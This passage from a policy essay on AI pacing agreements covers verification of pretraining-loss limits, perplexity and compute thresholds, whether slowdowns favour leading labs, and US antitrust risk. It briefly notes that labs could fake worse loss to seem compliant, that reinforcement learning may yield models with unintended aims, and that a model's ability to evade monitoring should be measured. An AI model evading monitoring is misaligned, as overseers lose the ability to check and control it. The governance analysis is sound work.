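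A laboratory could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no effort. This is the most damaging objection for an agreement between rivals, because a laboratory that cheated would appear to comply. The 1963 ban didn't have this problem because nobody could disguise an atmospheric explosion.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended aims. He says flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. The test ban similarly moved nuclear explosions underground, but that made them safer for the public, and more reinforcement learning might not be safer.

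Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores depend on how each company divides text into units and on the data it uses, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. He also notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have captured almost none of the progress OpenAI made between them. He still considers the measure useful, and so do some METR staff.

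Kaplan wants to track three more things alongside it: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These track the danger more closely, but they are harder for an outsider to measure, so they would probably depend on evaluators inside each company. The usual alternative is to limit computing power, but 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The highest limit among the treaty proposals described earlier, 10²⁷, would not have stopped any of those models.

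### Whether pacing protects the leaders

A general slowdown may suit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked for a slowdown. He grants that commercial competition is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. The Trump administration dismissed the same request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

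Kydd's test gives the charge some support. If every developer slows in proportion, the leader stays in front and its lead lasts longer. The leader therefore gives up little by proposing this, and the proposal is weak evidence of good faith. It would give up much more by slowing down while others caught up. An agreement can also raise R in a way that harms everyone else. If companies value mutual restraint because slower competition lets them set higher prices, they are in an assurance game with each other at their customers' expense.

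But a leader that fears a catastrophe would ask for the same thing. The terms of an agreement are better evidence of companies' motives. Companies that only want to protect their profits have no reason to accept limits that loosen when safety improves, or outside evaluators who can tell the public that a limit is no longer needed.

Such agreements could also violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification, and Felstead warns that a joint pause could count as one. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not accept safety as a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that they should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because it endangered the public.

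The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others pause work on similar models. If each company decides alone, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact but still risky. The commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove a conspiracy. In September a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged laboratories to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties can verify, which is close to the version with the greatest legal risk.

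Companies already face that risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a new suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown and may seek to show harm to paying subscribers. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption.

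Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies may not need an exemption, because existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A proposal in Lawfare would have the antitrust agencies announce that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research. That would help with shared research, but private plaintiffs could still sue over a pause.

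Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at a given level of capability, companies would not need to agree with each other. Each could slow down without trusting its American rivals, and none would gain an advantage at home by refusing to. He sees no sign that Congress will pass such a law soon, and it would not bind developers in China.
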